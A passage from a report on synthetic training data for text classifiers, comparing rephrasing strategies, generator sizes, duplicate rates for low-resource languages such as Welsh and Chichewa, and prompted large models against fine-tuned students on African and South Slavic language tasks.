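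Rephrasing is especially risky when labels are detailed, because the new version may leave out a condition but keep its code, and the student model then trains on a wrong label. When Llama 3.1 8B rephrased long notes whole, it kept only 31% of the original facts. Rephrasing them in chunks raised this to 79%, but the share of statements in the new version that the original note supported fell from 90% to 87%, because the model could no longer refer to the rest of the note.

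*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) summarises a comparison by Møller and colleagues across several social science tasks. Overall, human labels performed as well as generated data or better. Adding generated examples could help with rare classes, but it could also pass on the generator's biases.

These findings are compatible with *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, where students failed on rare classes. There, a model labelled existing texts, so it could miss a rare class. Asking a model for texts with a rare label, or rephrasing texts that people have already labelled, at least ensures that the class appears in the training set.

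### What a stronger generator changes

A larger generator makes little difference when the source text already supplies the content. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used Gemma 3 models of different sizes to rephrase web text and trained a 6.2-billion-parameter model on the result. Increasing the generator's size from 270 million to 1 billion parameters raised the trained model's average score by 2.46 points. Increasing it further to 12 billion added only 0.21 points, and the generators with 4 and 27 billion parameters did worse than the one with 1 billion. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, text rephrased by Llama-3 70B gave consistently worse results than text rephrased by the 8B version.

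The tasks a generator was trained on may matter more than its size. SmolLM2, a family of small models, did particularly well at rephrasing, probably because its training included rewriting tasks.

The generator's strength matters more when the generator itself has to supply the knowledge, as with Anikina and colleagues' Welsh intents and Guo and colleagues' graduate-level mathematics. In both cases, the stronger generator raised the student's score by eight to nine points.

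Newer generators may also produce fewer duplicates. When DeRenzi and colleagues generated Chichewa sentences, 37% of the 700,000 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were unique, compared with 86% of the 530,400 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The smaller total explains some of the difference, because the share of unique sentences falls as a set grows.

A model's general reputation is a poor guide to whether it is the best generator for a particular language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat OpenAI's models in eight of the ten languages DeRenzi and colleagues studied, but not in the other two. Having native speakers rate a few dozen sentences from each candidate is a cheap way to choose.

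### When to prompt a model directly

A stronger generator is usually a stronger classifier too, so better generated data doesn't necessarily make the student more worthwhile. Ojo and colleagues compared prompted models with AfroXLMR, a small model for African languages that they fine-tuned on real training data. The scores are averages over African languages, without examples in the prompts:

| Task | Fine-tuned AfroXLMR | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
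|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 63.4 |
| Topics | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 62.4 |
| Intents | 93.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 33.0 |
| Hate speech | 77.2 | 63.5 | 62.1 | 45.5 |
| Does one text follow from another? | 61.4 | 64.3 | 62.0 | 42.8 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched or beat the fine-tuned model on topics and inference but were far behind on intents and hate speech. With 40 intents, or a subtle distinction between "hateful" and "abusive", the right answer depends on how the dataset defines its labels. Five examples raised GPT-4o's hate speech score from 63.5 to 69.3, which fits this explanation.

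Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, found a similar divide with newer models. On sentiment in parliamentary speeches, most prompted models matched or beat a student fine-tuned on 13,000 real examples. On topics and types of web text, the fine-tuned students beat most prompted models. Across all the tests, GPT-5 had the best average rank (2.29), followed by GPT-4o (2.36) and the fine-tuned students (3.21). The students ranked closer to the top in South Slavic languages than in English. The prompts included label definitions but no examples, so the results probably understate what prompting can do.

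GPT-5 was no better overall than GPT-4o, so a newer model doesn't necessarily remove the need for fine-tuning. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models may do better.

Most of these fine-tuned students had thousands of real texts to learn from, so their lead on intents doesn't show that a student trained on generated requests would also beat a current model whose prompt contains the seeds. The Welsh team can test such a model before generating anything, by putting its descriptions and ten seeds per intent into the prompt and scoring the model on other real requests. The 100 examples in the prompt would make every request more expensive, so a student with the same accuracy could still be worth training.

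If the prompted model is clearly more accurate and the team has unlabelled requests from real users, the team can have the model label them. The model then has to read Welsh but doesn't have to write it. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues trained topic classifiers on real texts labelled by language models, and the classifiers still outperformed most of the prompted models.
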